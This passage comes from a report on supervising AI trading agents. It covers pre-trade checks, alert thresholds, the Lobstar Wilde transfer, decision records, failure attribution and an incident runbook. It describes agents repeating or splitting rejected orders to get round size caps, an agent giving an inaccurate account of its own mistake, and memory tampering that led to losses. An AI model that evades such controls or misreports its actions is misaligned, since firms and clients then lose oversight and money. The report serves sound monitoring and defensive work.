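FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 guidance to brokers, warns that agents may exceed their authority. FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access, where to require human review, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions. It also suggests logging prompts and outputs and recording which version of a model was in use. Its existing rules, including the duty to supervise, apply to AI. Ruppert writes that FINRA's members are beginning to explore using agents for tasks that include trade execution, but his article creates no new requirements.

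This guidance is easier to apply to a broker's own agent than to one a customer connects. Robinhood states that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents its customers connect. FINRA's options rule requires brokers to approve customers for particular kinds of trades, but Wang and Saxena note that this approval is based on the person's experience and finances, not the software's reliability. They propose a separate approval level for agents that excludes uncovered options. By their count, this would prevent unbounded losses on all six broker interfaces that now allow them.

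In a letter of 23 June, Representatives Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other House Democrats asked the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, 13 questions about agentic trading. They wanted to know whether a customer's use of an outside agent changes a broker's legal duties, what liability the agent's developer bears and whether Congress needs to pass new laws. They requested written answers by 31 July. They also urged the SEC to revisit the issues in its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive software, which it withdrew in June 2025.

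The letter asked whether the SEC had required or recommended limits on funding, positions and order size, or procedures for approving trades. It did not mention a limit on an order's worst possible loss. The SEC's market access rule has a similar gap for options. Wang and Saxena note that even with the rule's caps on size and credit, an uncovered option can have no maximum loss.

A firm choosing a broker for its agent can ask for these limits in writing and test them with practice orders. Without such an agreement, it should assume the broker will hold it responsible for every order the agent places, as tastytrade and Robinhood do in their published terms.

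## Pre-trade checks, surveillance alerts and alert thresholds

A pre-trade check stops an agent's bad orders one at a time. A firm needs alerts to learn that the agent has begun to produce more bad orders, and the check affects which alerts the firm will see. In November 2026, Nandi and Bose measured this effect with TradeGauntlet, a simulated market in which they could switch checks on and off while replaying the same random market events.

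### Two agents in a simulated order book

An order book lists the buy and sell orders waiting at each price. TradeGauntlet's book covers a single security, with three price levels on each side and 10 lots (units of the security) at each level. Background orders refill it every second. In some sessions the book also affects the price, which rises when waiting buy orders outweigh sell orders and falls when sell orders outweigh buy orders.

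Claude Haiku 5.5 traded in 1,440 sessions and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 240, each lasting 12 minutes. Once a minute, the model received the order book, its waiting orders, its trades and the reason for any rejection, and replied with its next orders. In half of the sessions, its job was to buy 40 lots cheaply. In the other half, it was a market maker, which offers to buy and sell at the same time to try to earn the difference between the two prices. Half of the prompts for each job included a one-sentence reminder about conduct.

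Nandi and Bose compared two sets of checks with no checks. The first set, applied to each order, rejects an order for more than twice the quantity that other traders normally show at the best price, which usually means more than 20 lots. It also rejects an order that would put the agent at a third price level on one side or trade against one of its own waiting orders. The second set adds a cap of the same 20 lots on the agent's waiting orders on one side plus the new order. Without that cap, six 10-lot orders at one price would all pass, much like the example agent's six purchases.

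Surveillance software then checked for four patterns. Three are signs of spoofing, in which a trader displays orders it does not intend to execute, trades on the other side and then cancels the displayed orders. The fourth is a self-match, a trade in which the agent is both buyer and seller.

All the conduct alerts in the 1,680 sessions were self-matches and came from market making. Suppose the agent has an order waiting to buy at 100. A minute later it decides the price is too high and offers to sell at 100, and the two orders trade with each other. Regulators treat deliberate self-trading as manipulation because it makes a market look busier than it is. An agent revising its prices can trade with itself by accident, and the alert does not show whether the trade was deliberate.

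| Market maker | Sessions with a self-match | Average two-sided fills, in lots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet, no checks | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| Sonnet, all checks | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet with reminder, no checks | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| Sonnet with reminder, all checks | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |
| Haiku, no checks | 2 of 120 | 13.3 |
| Haiku, all checks | 0 of 120 | 14.0 |
| Haiku with reminder, no checks | 1 of 120 | 10.9 |
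| Haiku with reminder, all checks | 0 of 120 | 10.5 |

Two-sided fills are the smaller of the quantity bought and the quantity sold, so they measure how much market making the agent completed. The Sonnet results are imprecise because each group of 30 sessions used only 15 market paths. The models ran with extended thinking off and might have avoided some self-matches with it on.

The reminder reduced Sonnet's self-matches with no detectable loss of fills. Haiku rarely traded with itself even without the reminder, and it lost 2.8 lots a session with the reminder, for no detectable benefit. A firm that adds a sentence to an agent's prompt should therefore test it on the model it uses. This needn't be expensive, since the whole study cost $18.60 in model fees.

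### The cost of false rejections

The checks reduced Sonnet's two-sided fills by 3.2 lots, or about 15%, across the sessions with and without the reminder. They rejected 89 of Sonnet's orders. The limit on price levels accounted for 63 of these, the ban on self-matches for 16 and the cap on total quantity for 9. Without the checks, Sonnet had triggered alerts only by trading with itself, so most of the rejected orders probably would not have triggered one. A firm with these results could keep the ban on self-matches and try a looser limit on price levels.

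The number of orders each check rejects is only a rough guide to how much legitimate trading volume it prevents. Nandi and Bose also ran scripted traders with legitimate strategies, including a large market maker that often replaced its orders. The size cap rejected about 20 of its orders per session. A throttle, which blocked new orders once the trader had cancelled more than 90% of at least 20 recent ones, rejected about 7. Yet in a separate comparison, switching off only the throttle restored almost all of the lost volume.

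The throttle's effect on trading was also easy to underestimate in a short trial. Its lookback window was 30 minutes, while a normal session lasted 12. With the checks on, the large market maker traded 14% less in the short sessions but 75% less in one-hour sessions, because the throttle repeatedly blocked it from trading. A firm should run its trials for much longer than the lookback window of any of its checks.

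Lost volume can also overstate the harm. A more patient scripted market maker lost 31% of its volume to the checks, with no detectable change in its profit. For a long-term buyer such as the example agent, a false rejection mostly means a delay. If the price moves by 0.5% while a trader reviews a $190,000 order, the book gains or loses $950. Taking up the trader's time and attention may do more harm than the delay.

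Surveillance alerts can miss manipulation and flag legitimate trading. Nandi and Bose used programs to search for manipulative order patterns that the surveillance rules would miss, and found some. A detector trained on such patterns caught them all but also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a large, legitimate market maker. Sharp cut-offs cause another kind of error, because a small change in timing can determine whether an alert is triggered. One spoofing rule applied only to orders cancelled within 180 seconds. A legitimate market maker that replaced its orders every 170 seconds triggered alerts in 39 of 40 sessions, while one that replaced them every 190 seconds triggered none.

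### Why a check silences its own alert

With the pre-trade checks on, Sonnet's self-match alerts fell to zero, but it still submitted 16 orders that would have traded against its own existing orders. The check rejected them, so no trade occurred to trigger an alert. Someone who read only the surveillance report would think that Sonnet had stopped making the mistake.

Nandi and Bose prove a similar result for one of the spoofing rules. Suppose other traders show 10 lots at the best price, the check lets the agent have at most 20 lots waiting on one side, and the alert requires at least 30. The agent's total is at most 20 lots when the check accepts an order, and until the next order is accepted it can only shrink, through trades or cancellations, so it can't reach 30. In general, if the check caps the total at *m* times the normal quantity and the alert requires *k* times that quantity, the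 alert can never fire when *m* is less than *k*. Zero alerts is then a result of the settings, and is not evidence of how the agent behaved or how accurate the alert is.

The example agent's $200,000 cap has the same effect. An alert for any order above $200,000 that reaches the broker will never fire while the check works. The firm should keep the alert anyway, because if it fires, the check has failed, as Citigroup's control on duplicate orders once did.

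To learn about the agent, the firm has to monitor the proposals its pre-trade check rejects, but its surveillance system may never receive them. Article 13 of RTS 6, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Automated surveillance system to detect market manipulation*, requires software that monitors a firm's orders and transactions for signs of manipulation. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), which covered ten trading firms, found that many ran their checks at an internal gateway, so an order that failed never left the firm. The gateway is a good place for the check, but the broker and the exchange have no record of proposals rejected there. If the surveillance system takes its data from them, the firm has to send it the rejections separately.

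ESMA expects real-time monitoring to include alerts from pre-trade checks. It says these alerts can lead to action against an algorithm in one share, in one market or everywhere, whereas blocking an order affects only that order. The rest of this section sets thresholds for these alerts.

### Rejections that need no counting

Some rejections should open an incident the first time they occur. For the example agent, these include a proposal to buy a forbidden instrument or to sell short. The mandate bans both completely, so neither has a normal daily count to compare against. If the agent proposed a forbidden instrument by chance about once every 500 trading days, a single proposal would be rarer than most of the statistical alarms below.

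Sometimes the agent will be right and the list of permitted securities will be wrong. For example, the agent may propose an order for a company that joined the S&P 500 that morning, before anyone updated the list. Opening an incident is still useful, because the check will keep rejecting valid orders until someone corrects the list. The runbook's severity levels can keep the response proportionate.

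### A threshold for a single day

Rejections for size are more routine. Suppose the example agent makes about 20 proposals a day and the check rejects an average of three for size. Opening an incident for each would waste a lot of time, but the desk would want to know if the number rose.

If the rejections occur independently and at a steady average rate, their daily number follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of three, the probability of exactly *n* rejections in a day is

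P(*n*) = e⁻³ × 3ⁿ / n!

The probabilities for eight or more add up to 1.2%, so a normal agent would reach eight on about three of the roughly 252 trading days in a year. A threshold of seven would give about eight false alarms a year, and a threshold of nine about one.

A threshold of eight rejections a day works well for a sudden fault but less well for a moderate rise. If the average doubles to six a day, the agent reaches the threshold on only about a quarter of days, and there is a 23% chance that a full trading week passes without an alarm.

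### A running total for a smaller rise

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) alarm combines evidence from several days. Each day the firm adds the number of rejections to a running total and subtracts a fixed allowance. If the total would fall below zero, the firm sets it to zero, so that a quiet month can't offset a bad week. The alarm sounds when the total passes a limit.

Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, give the standard formula for the allowance. To detect a rise from three a day to six, it is

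(6 − 3) / ln(6 / 3) = 3 / 0.693 = 4.33.

On a normal day the count is on average 1.33 below the allowance, so the total tends to stay near zero. After the rise it is on average 1.67 above, so the total climbs. Here are four days with an illustrative limit of 5:

| Day | Rejections | Count minus 4.33 | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.67 | 2.34 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.67 | 3.01 |
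| 4 | 7 | 2.67 | 5.68 |

The total passes the limit on day four, although no single day reaches eight rejections. None of the four daily counts is unusual alone, but a normal agent would have only about a 0.3% chance of 23 or more rejections in four days.

The two alarms compare as follows, assuming Poisson counts throughout:

| | Eight or more in a day | Running total above 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
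| Average time between false alarms | 84 trading days | About 160 trading days |
| Average time to detect a rise to six a day | About 4 days | About 4 days |

The running total detects this rise about as fast as the daily threshold and gives roughly half as many false alarms. The daily threshold is still useful, because a single day with eight or nine rejections would not take the running total from zero past 5. Using both would produce at most four or five false alarms a year for this agent.

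Public health agencies use the same method to detect outbreaks. *Validity and timeliness of syndromic influenza surveillance during the autumn/winter wave*, a study of the 2009 flu pandemic, applied it to daily numbers of patients with respiratory symptoms. The study also describes a "head start", which means starting the total above zero so that the alarm sounds sooner. A trading firm could do this after repairing a fault, for example by restarting the total at 2.5. If the repair has not worked, the alarm will probably sound again a day or two earlier than if the total had restarted at zero.

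### Assumptions behind the alarms

The calculations assume that the normal average is three rejections a day. If the firm estimates that average from 60 rejections over 20 days in shadow mode, the standard error is √60 / 20, or about 0.4 a day, so the true average could easily be 3.5. A normal agent would then reach eight rejections on nearly seven days a year instead of three. With 200 days of data, the standard error would be about 0.12.

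Heidema and colleagues show that the running total is also sensitive to such errors. Some earlier research recommended at least 200 past observations, or about ten months of trading for a daily count. In Heidema and colleagues' simulations with estimated averages, the true time between false alarms was shorter than intended in 40–60% of cases, and more data did not fix this. Their proposed method sets a more cautious limit to allow for the uncertainty. A firm with a new agent should expect its first limit to be wrong and plan to revise it.

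Another assumption is that the agent proposes a similar number of orders each day. If it proposes 40 instead of 20, rejections will probably double even if the agent is no worse. The firm can scale the allowance to the number of proposals, or monitor the percentage rejected. With exactly 20 proposals and a 15% chance of rejecting each, eight or more rejections would occur on about 0.6% of days, so the Poisson figure of 1.2% is somewhat too high for a small, fixed number of orders.

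The assumption most likely to fail is that rejections are independent. Suppose the agent makes one size error a day on average, but submits each bad order three times. The average is still three rejections a day, but the agent will now have eight or more on 8% of days, or about 20 days a year. According to *Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity* (2023), most research on these alarms assumes that counts remain Poisson after something goes wrong and only the average changes. A fault that makes an agent retry its orders would break that assumption, so the firm should count each group of linked attempts once.

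The desk should also notice when rejections stop. If rejections average three a day, about 5% of days will have none by chance, but three such days in a row would happen by chance only about once in 8,000 tries. The agent may have improved or stopped trading, but the check may also have failed, so someone should send a test order of $230,000 to confirm that it is still rejected.

### Choosing the limit

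The limit need not be 5. To choose one, the firm decides how many false alarms it can investigate, then finds the smallest limit that keeps them within that number, either by simulating thousands of normal days or with the more exact calculation that Heidema and colleagues use. For this agent, raising the limit from 5 to 6 would roughly double the time between false alarms and delay the detection of a rise to six a day by a little over half a day.

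The firm should then run the alarm on its own shadow-mode records, because real rejections won't follow the Poisson distribution exactly. If the alarm sounds much more often than the calculation predicted, the likely causes are repeated attempts, changes in the number of proposals or a few unusually volatile days. The firm can also add artificial faults to the records, such as a week with twice as many rejections, and measure how long the alarm takes to sound.

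False alarms also increase with the number of agents. Ten agents with both alarms would produce up to about 46 false alarms a year, or roughly one a week, which a small team could handle. Fifty agents would produce nearly one each trading day. The FCA found that some firms had few staff responsible for a large volume of market abuse alerts. Other firms randomly sampled closed alerts for a second review, which would also be useful for an agent's rejections. If staff have closed 200 size rejections as routine, a second person could recheck ten of them.

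### Repeated attempts after a rejection

A firm can learn more from what an agent does after a rejection than from the rejection itself. Suppose the check rejects a $230,000 purchase because it exceeds the $200,000 cap.

| The agent's next step | A reasonable response |
| --- | --- |
| It proposes $195,000 and stops | Accept the order and count one rejection |
| It proposes $230,000 again | Reject it, link it to the first attempt and open an incident at the third |
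| It proposes two orders of $115,000 | Hold the second for a person |
| It proposes an option on the same shares | Open an incident at once |

Together, the two $115,000 orders make the purchase that the check has just rejected, even though each is within the cap and their total may be well within the position limit. ESMA does not let human traders get round a hard block this way. One practical rule is that once the agent has an order rejected for size, the $200,000 cap applies to its combined purchases of that share for the rest of the day. The desk can still approve the larger purchase.

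The right diagnosis depends on what the agent knew about its earlier rejections. In TradeGauntlet, the model saw why its orders were rejected and could adapt. In the simulation by Luo and colleagues, each prompt omitted the earlier messages. An agent that can't see its last rejection may well repeat the same order, and the remedy is to show it the rejection. If an agent has seen the reason code and submits the same order five more times, the firm has less reason to trust it. Luo and colleagues caution that a rejected order does not by itself show intent. Neither does a split order, since traders routinely divide large purchases.

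A reason code for a breach of the order-size cap helps the agent correct an honest mistake, but the agent also learns from it exactly what to change to get the order through. The agent should probably still receive the code, because guessing would lead to more bad proposals. However, the firm should judge the next few proposals together with the rejected one.

### Checks that run on stale positions

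Both alarms depend on the pre-trade check rejecting the orders it should. If the check uses out-of-date holdings data, it can accept a purchase that takes Northfield over the position limit. It then records no rejection or reason code, so neither alarm goes off.

ESMA expects even firms that do no algorithmic trading to have controls that warn about old data feeds. When the example agent's check rejects a proposal because the holdings are too old, it should return a distinct reason code. The desk should count these rejections separately from size rejections, because a burst of them suggests a problem with the data feed, and adding them to the agent's total could trigger a false alarm about the agent.

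When the feed recovers, software should rerun the check on every order accepted during the delay. The Northfield purchase would now fail. It reached the market, so it is a breach, not a near miss, and the firm should open an incident even if the shares have since risen.

Holdings can also cross a limit without a new order. TradeGauntlet's cap on total quantity is checked only when the agent submits an order, and is not rechecked for waiting orders when the market changes. Similarly, a position limit checked only at submission would miss a breach caused by rising share prices. The firm should therefore compare the whole book with the mandate at regular intervals, perhaps every few minutes and again after the close. This would also catch gradual drift like that seen in FinPersona-Bench.

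A second AI model is a poor substitute for accurate account figures. When Luo and colleagues asked four models to review orders that the rule engine had rejected, every order they wrongly approved broke a limit on cash, holdings or borrowing. The models caught all the orders that broke the daily price limit or the ban on reselling shares bought the same day. They had correct account figures, so a reviewer with outdated figures would probably do worse on the orders that depend on them.

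## The Lobstar Wilde transfer and the records an investigation needs

A firm can learn from an alert that an agent has gone wrong, but to find out why, it needs records of the information the agent had and what it did. In February 2026 a crypto trading agent called Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger its entire holding of one token, about 52 million units, when the intended amount was apparently about $300 worth. The agent had been trading with real money for only a few days. Several conflicting explanations soon appeared.

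### What happened

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built the agent on OpenClaw, a framework for running AI agents. On 20 February he gave it a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, the goal was to turn this into $1 million. Strangers then created a token called LOBSTAR in the agent's honour and gave its wallet 5% of the supply. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR and sending it to people who begged from it on the social network X.

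Pash, writing as pashpashpash, published his own account in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, which HODL FM dates to 23 February. He describes this sequence:

1. The agent produced a tool name longer than 200 characters. The model's provider rejected the message, and because the message stayed in the conversation, the session could not continue.
2. OpenClaw normally prompts an agent to save important facts to disk before it condenses a long conversation. This session crashed first, so that step never ran.
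3. Pash started a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations. It recovered its habits, but not the knowledge that it already owned millions of tokens.
4. A user asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 of LOBSTAR and then checked its balance.
5. It mistook the whole balance for the purchase it had just made, and sent all of it.

Pash describes no limit on transfer size. He had told the agent to be itself and have fun, so it had no written mandate to break. A $1,000 cap enforced outside the agent would have stopped the transfer, whatever the cause.

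### How much the agent lost

ChainCatcher gives the amount as 52,439,283 tokens. Sikder (2026), *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, estimates their value at about $250,000, SolanaFloor at $441,000 and Pash at $450,000. These estimates imply prices of about 0.48, 0.84 and 0.86 cents per token.

Sikder and SolanaFloor both say their figures are the value at the time of the transfer, but the higher one looks closer. Edge & Node, a software company, reports that the token rose by more than 30% as the story spread, briefly taking the value of the whole supply above $11 million. That suggests a starting value of about $8.5 million, and 5% of that is roughly $420,000. The lower figure may reflect a price after the recipient had started selling. It may also have come from the agent, which wrote of "a quarter million dollars" in a post that ForkLog quotes.

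The recipient sold the tokens within about 15 minutes and reportedly received only around $40,000, because there were too few buyers for such a large sale. Pash would probably have received a similar amount from a quick sale. A firm's incident report should therefore give the quantity, the market price at the time and an estimate of what a quick sale would have raised.

### Competing explanations

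Sikder reports that the intended transfer was 52,439 tokens and that the agent sent about a thousand times as many. At the prices above, 52,439 tokens would have been worth between $250 and $450, a plausible amount for a gift. But the agent sent the wallet's entire balance, and a slip of three decimal places would be unlikely to match that balance exactly. Someone may have worked out the "intended" number afterwards by dividing the actual one by 1,000.

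Another version of the decimal theory, in which the agent misread its balance of 52,439,283 as 52,439.283, is harder to dismiss. The balance would then have looked like the result of a roughly $300 purchase, and sending all of it would have seemed correct. This version is compatible with Pash's account and would explain why the agent did not treat the number as unusual.

MolTrust, a company that sells trust services for AI agents, blames a parsing error in which the agent's code confused the recipient's address with the amount. A Solana address is a long string of letters and digits, so confusing the two doesn't explain why the amount matched the wallet's balance. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, says the agent misinterpreted the request. This doesn't explain how a request for 4 SOL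 became a transfer of the whole balance.

The blockchain shows how many tokens moved, when and to whom, but not why. Pash's account is the best public evidence of the cause, because he could see the agent's logs and his explanation accounts for the amount. But he owned the agent, and some traders suspected a publicity stunt. He also writes that the knowledge of the 5% allocation existed only in the crashed session, yet says that the agent read transcripts of its old conversations. Without the logs, an outsider can't tell whether the transcripts left out the balance or the agent overlooked it.

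The agent's own explanation was worse. According to Edge & Node, the agent wrote that it had "just tried to send a beggar four dollars", when the user had asked for 4 SOL, worth about 80 times as much. The agent may have confused the units or been joking, but an investigator who believed the post would start by looking for a $4 transfer that never happened.

An investigator should check each statement in such an explanation against a record. The most useful record here would have been the LOBSTAR balance just before the $300 purchase, because it would have shown that nearly all of the 52 million tokens were already there. The problem also occurs outside trading. Ren and colleagues describe a study of financial classification tasks in which models misidentified the inputs that had driven their answers.

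### The records for one decision

Ren and colleagues propose testing a firm's records by whether a reviewer can reconstruct one decision without relying on the agent's own account. The table applies the main records they recommend to the Lobstar Wilde transfer and to the example agent's sixth Northfield purchase.

| Record | Lobstar Wilde | Sixth Northfield purchase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs, with times and sources | The request for 4 SOL and every balance the agent read | Prices, news and the holdings data the agent received |
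| Model, prompt and software versions | The model, its identity files and the outdated OpenClaw version Pash was running | The model, prompt, settings and rule set in use at 10:31 |
| Memory and positions | What the agent reloaded after the restart, and its true balance | The agent's notes and the firm's own record of five earlier orders |
| Stated reasoning | What it wrote before the transfer, and its later post | "Opens a new position" |
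| Link to authority | Any permission or limit covering the transfer | Mandate version 4 and the rejection's reason code |
| Human interventions | Pash's restart and his instruction to catch up | Approvals, overrides, restarts and changes to the prompt |
| Outside confirmation | The blockchain's record of the transfer | The broker's record of the first five orders |

The human intervention that mattered most in the Lobstar Wilde case was the restart, which a log of approvals alone would not include. A firm should therefore log restarts as well as approvals. It should also record what the agent loaded into its working text, because a note on disk has no effect on a decision if the agent never reads it.

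The agent must not be able to edit these records. Lobstar Wilde could rewrite the file that described its identity, which may be harmless for a personality but would make the file poor evidence. US rules already require brokers to keep electronic records in a form nobody can overwrite or with an audit trail from which they can restore the original. According to Ren and colleagues, these rules don't settle whether an agent's prompts and memory changes count as records. A firm would be wise to treat them as records.

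The reconstruction test has five elements: timed inputs, reasoning, the order's link to its intent, the model version and configuration, and human intervention. None of the studies that Ren and colleagues reviewed records all five, and the most complete ones record three. NextFund, a platform that tracks agents' portfolios, keeps inputs, reasoning and order links. The AIS design keeps order links, approvals and the version of the rules, but not the reasoning. These counts are provisional because one person did the coding and sometimes worked from summaries. They also cover only published research, and some trading firms may keep better records privately.

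### What a rerun can show

With good records, an investigator can give the agent the same inputs and see whether it makes the same decision. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 runs on two invented tasks, reviewing suspicious transactions and handling faulty data. The models repeated each case three or eight times.

| Model and task | Runs per case | Cases with the same decision every time | Cases with the same tools in the same order every time |
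| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4, faulty data | 3 | 84% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, transactions | 3 | 82% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, transactions | 8 | 86% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, transactions | 8 | 100% | 100% |

In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 received a record with a negative trade price and chose to quarantine it in all three runs. But it called the tool that alerts a person only in the first run. Someone who compared only the final decisions would have missed this difference.

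The percentages depend on the number of runs. A model that gives its usual answer 90% of the time, and one other answer otherwise, will give the same answer in all of three runs 73% of the time, but in all of eight runs only 43%. The study's software also recorded a default decision whenever it couldn't read the model's answer, which may have made some models look more consistent. The study tested old models, and current ones may behave differently.

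Ren and colleagues cite an earlier version of the study, which included more than 4,700 runs and reported repeatability of 50–96% for the leading models. Khatchadourian has since removed a portfolio task because its totals and labels were inconsistent. In the two remaining tasks, the Claude and Gemini models repeated their decisions in 64–94% of cases.

A single rerun is therefore weak evidence, whether or not it matches. Running the decision many times with the suspected fault and many times without it is better. Suppose the example agent proposes the sixth Northfield purchase in nine of ten runs when the holdings feed omits the earlier orders, and in one of ten when the feed is correct. If the feed made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance in only about one in 900 such comparisons, so the investigator could be fairly confident that the feed was at fault.

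These reruns need stored copies of the data the agent received, since a live feed will have changed. If the agent requests data it did not request the first time, no stored copy will exist, and the investigator should mark that run as incomplete. The vendor may also have changed or retired the model.

### Automated diagnosis

A long log is tedious to read, so a firm may want software to find the mistake. The standard test is Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents working mostly on research and web tasks. The software has to name the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. Ren and colleagues cite the original 2025 result, in which the best method found the agent in 53.5% of failures and the step in 14.2%. The 14.2% figure may slightly understate the early results, because *Structural Baselines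 Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives original step scores of 25.5% and 8.8% on the benchmark's two parts.

Scores have since improved considerably. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 turn each log into a map of which steps influenced which, then search the map for the error. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) traced errors back from the final failure and asked whether correcting each suspect step would have prevented that failure. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) selected the steps that seem to have fed into the final result and gave only those to the model in full. They also gave the model the correct answer to each Who&When task, which an investigator may not have. The first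 two rows below combine the scores for the benchmark's two parts.

| Method and test | Responsible agent | Exact step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bakish and colleagues, Who&When | about 69% | about 47% |
| Liao and colleagues, Who&When | about 69% | about 45% |
| Luo, Ling and Fang, Who&When | 70% | 46% |
| Luo, Ling and Fang, runs averaging 156 steps | 52% | 24% |

The best methods still miss the exact step in more than half of these failures, and they do worse on long runs. A method can also get some answers right without analysing the run. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that always blaming the first step is right 16% of the time on the 126 shorter runs in Who&When.

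Duan and colleagues' method found the exact faulty step in 91% of runs where researchers had inserted the error, but in only 27% of natural failures from another benchmark. A firm that tests its diagnostic software only on planted faults will probably overestimate how well it diagnoses natural ones.

A single trading agent may be easier to diagnose than a team. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left single-agent runs out of one test because existing methods already solved nearly all of them, though that benchmark also used planted errors. Software can help by suggesting several steps to check. On the 126 shorter runs, which average about nine steps, the top three suggestions from Duan and colleagues' method included the labelled step 78% of the time, compared with about 35% for three random guesses.

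Formatting the log better may also help. When Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, without changing their content, Claude Sonnet 4's score for finding the step rose from 21% to 48% on the shorter runs. The newer Opus 5 gained only about two points.

An investigation that looks for one decisive step can also be too narrow. In the Lobstar Wilde case, the earliest error was arguably the overlong tool name, but if Pash fixed only that, the agent could still lose its memory in the next crash. He would also need to make the agent save a record of its holdings, check its balance before and after a purchase, and stay within a transfer limit.

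### Tracing a corrupted memory

After finding the source of an error, investigators still need to determine which other decisions it affected. One false note in an agent's memory can influence its orders for weeks. Ren and colleagues describe TradeTrap, an experiment in which tampering with an agent's stored state led to a 61% loss and false memories persisted from one session to the next.

Ren and colleagues suggest linking each note to its source and each order to the notes the agent used for it. Suppose the example agent reads a false headline about Northfield on Monday.

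| Day | Record | Link | Affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | Note 1: "Northfield has won a large government contract" | Came from the false headline | Yes |
| Tuesday | Order A: buy Northfield | Used note 1 | Yes |
| Wednesday | Note 2: "Northfield's suppliers should grow" | Came from note 1 | Yes |
| Thursday | Order B: buy Eastgate, a supplier | Used note 2 | Yes |
| Thursday | Order C: buy a drug company | Used neither note | No |

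The investigator starts with a set *A*₀ that contains only note 1, then repeatedly adds every record that came from or used something already in the set:

*A*ₙ₊₁ = *A*ₙ ∪ {records linked directly to anything in *A*ₙ}.

The first pass adds order A and note 2, the second adds order B, and the third adds nothing, so the search stops. Searching the orders for "Northfield" would have missed order B. The firm has to correct both notes, because otherwise the agent could recreate the false belief from note 2.

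The set should include rejected proposals and decisions not to trade, since a false note can also stop an agent from selling. It will probably include some decisions that the note didn't change, because an agent can read a note and ignore it. Rerunning the decisions in the set with and without the note can help identify which ones it changed.

An error can also spread through the portfolio without the agent reading the note again. If order A uses most of the room under Northfield's position limit, the pre-trade check may reject a sensible purchase the following week. The investigator should calculate what the holdings and cash would have been without the affected orders, then look for later decisions that depended on the difference.

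If the firm hasn't kept these links, it has to treat every decision since Monday as suspect unless it can show that the agent didn't load the note. At 20 proposals a day, that means 100 suspect decisions after one trading week. A memory loss like Lobstar Wilde's leaves no false note to trace, so the review should cover every decision from the restart until someone has restored and checked the agent's record of its holdings.

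Ren and colleagues found no agent design that records which later decisions relied on which belief. They suggest testing such a system by planting a known fault, then counting how many affected decisions a reviewer finds and how many unaffected ones the reviewer wrongly flags. A firm could do this in shadow mode by giving the example agent a false headline and asking a reviewer who doesn't know about it to find the affected decisions.

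## The incident runbook, with a worked incident

Records that an investigation needs can be lost in the first minutes of an incident. Lobstar Wilde's crash erased the agent's record of its holdings, and Knight's staff made their fault worse by removing code before they had found the cause. A runbook sets out in advance who may stop the agent, what they do first and who decides when it can trade again.

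*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from NIST, the US government's standards institute, is a good starting point. It covers an incident from preparation to recovery, but it is about cybersecurity and no longer gives detailed steps, because these change quickly and vary between organisations. NIST recommends that each organisation document its own procedures for the most common incidents. This runbook does that for the example agent, using NIST's general structure, the European Commission's RTS 6 and FIA's advice on stopping orders. The severity levels and most of the time targets are suggestions, and a firm with a faster agent would need shorter times.

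### Triggers and severity levels

NIST distinguishes an event, which is anything observable on a system, from an incident, which meets criteria that the organisation has set in advance. For the example agent, any of these should open an incident:

- a proposal that breaks an absolute ban, such as a short sale
- a third attempt at an order that the check has already rejected
- an alarm on the number of rejections
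- a difference between the agent's record of its holdings and the broker's
- an order at the broker that the pre-trade check did not approve
- a failed data feed, a failed reconciliation or an outage at the model's supplier
- a call from the broker, the exchange or a client about the agent's orders.

The last trigger needs a phone number that someone answers. RTS 6 requires firms to give regulators, exchanges and certain brokers access at all times to the staff who monitor trading.

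When an algorithm trades in an unanticipated way, RTS 6 also requires the monitoring system to raise an alert within five seconds. This monitoring should cover triggered pre-trade checks too, so a rejected proposal should appear on someone's screen almost at once. RTS 6 requires only that staff act "in a timely manner", so the runbook has to specify a response time in minutes.

| Level | Event | Who leads | First human response | What the agent may do meanwhile |
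| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | One near miss | Trader in charge | Within 15 minutes | Trade, except in the share concerned |
| 2 | Repeated near misses, or one caused by faulty data | Risk officer on duty | Within 5 minutes | Nothing |
| 3 | An executed breach | Risk officer on duty | Within 1 minute | Nothing, and staff use the kill function on it |
| 4 | A breach that affects clients or the market | Senior manager | Immediately | Nothing, and staff may stop the whole desk or firm |

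If nobody opens a level 1 alert within 15 minutes, software should raise it to level 2 and pause the agent. Otherwise, the agent would keep trading for as long as people ignored the alert.

An executed breach is level 3 even if it made money. When staff can't tell whether an order has filled, they should assume that it has and lower the level later if they were wrong. Level 4 covers losses to clients, a visible effect on a share's price and a fault that has spread to several agents. NIST advises against handling incidents in the order they arrive, so staff should move from an older level 1 incident to a new level 3 one.

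### Who may stop the agent

| Role | Deputy | May stop the agent alone? | Main task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
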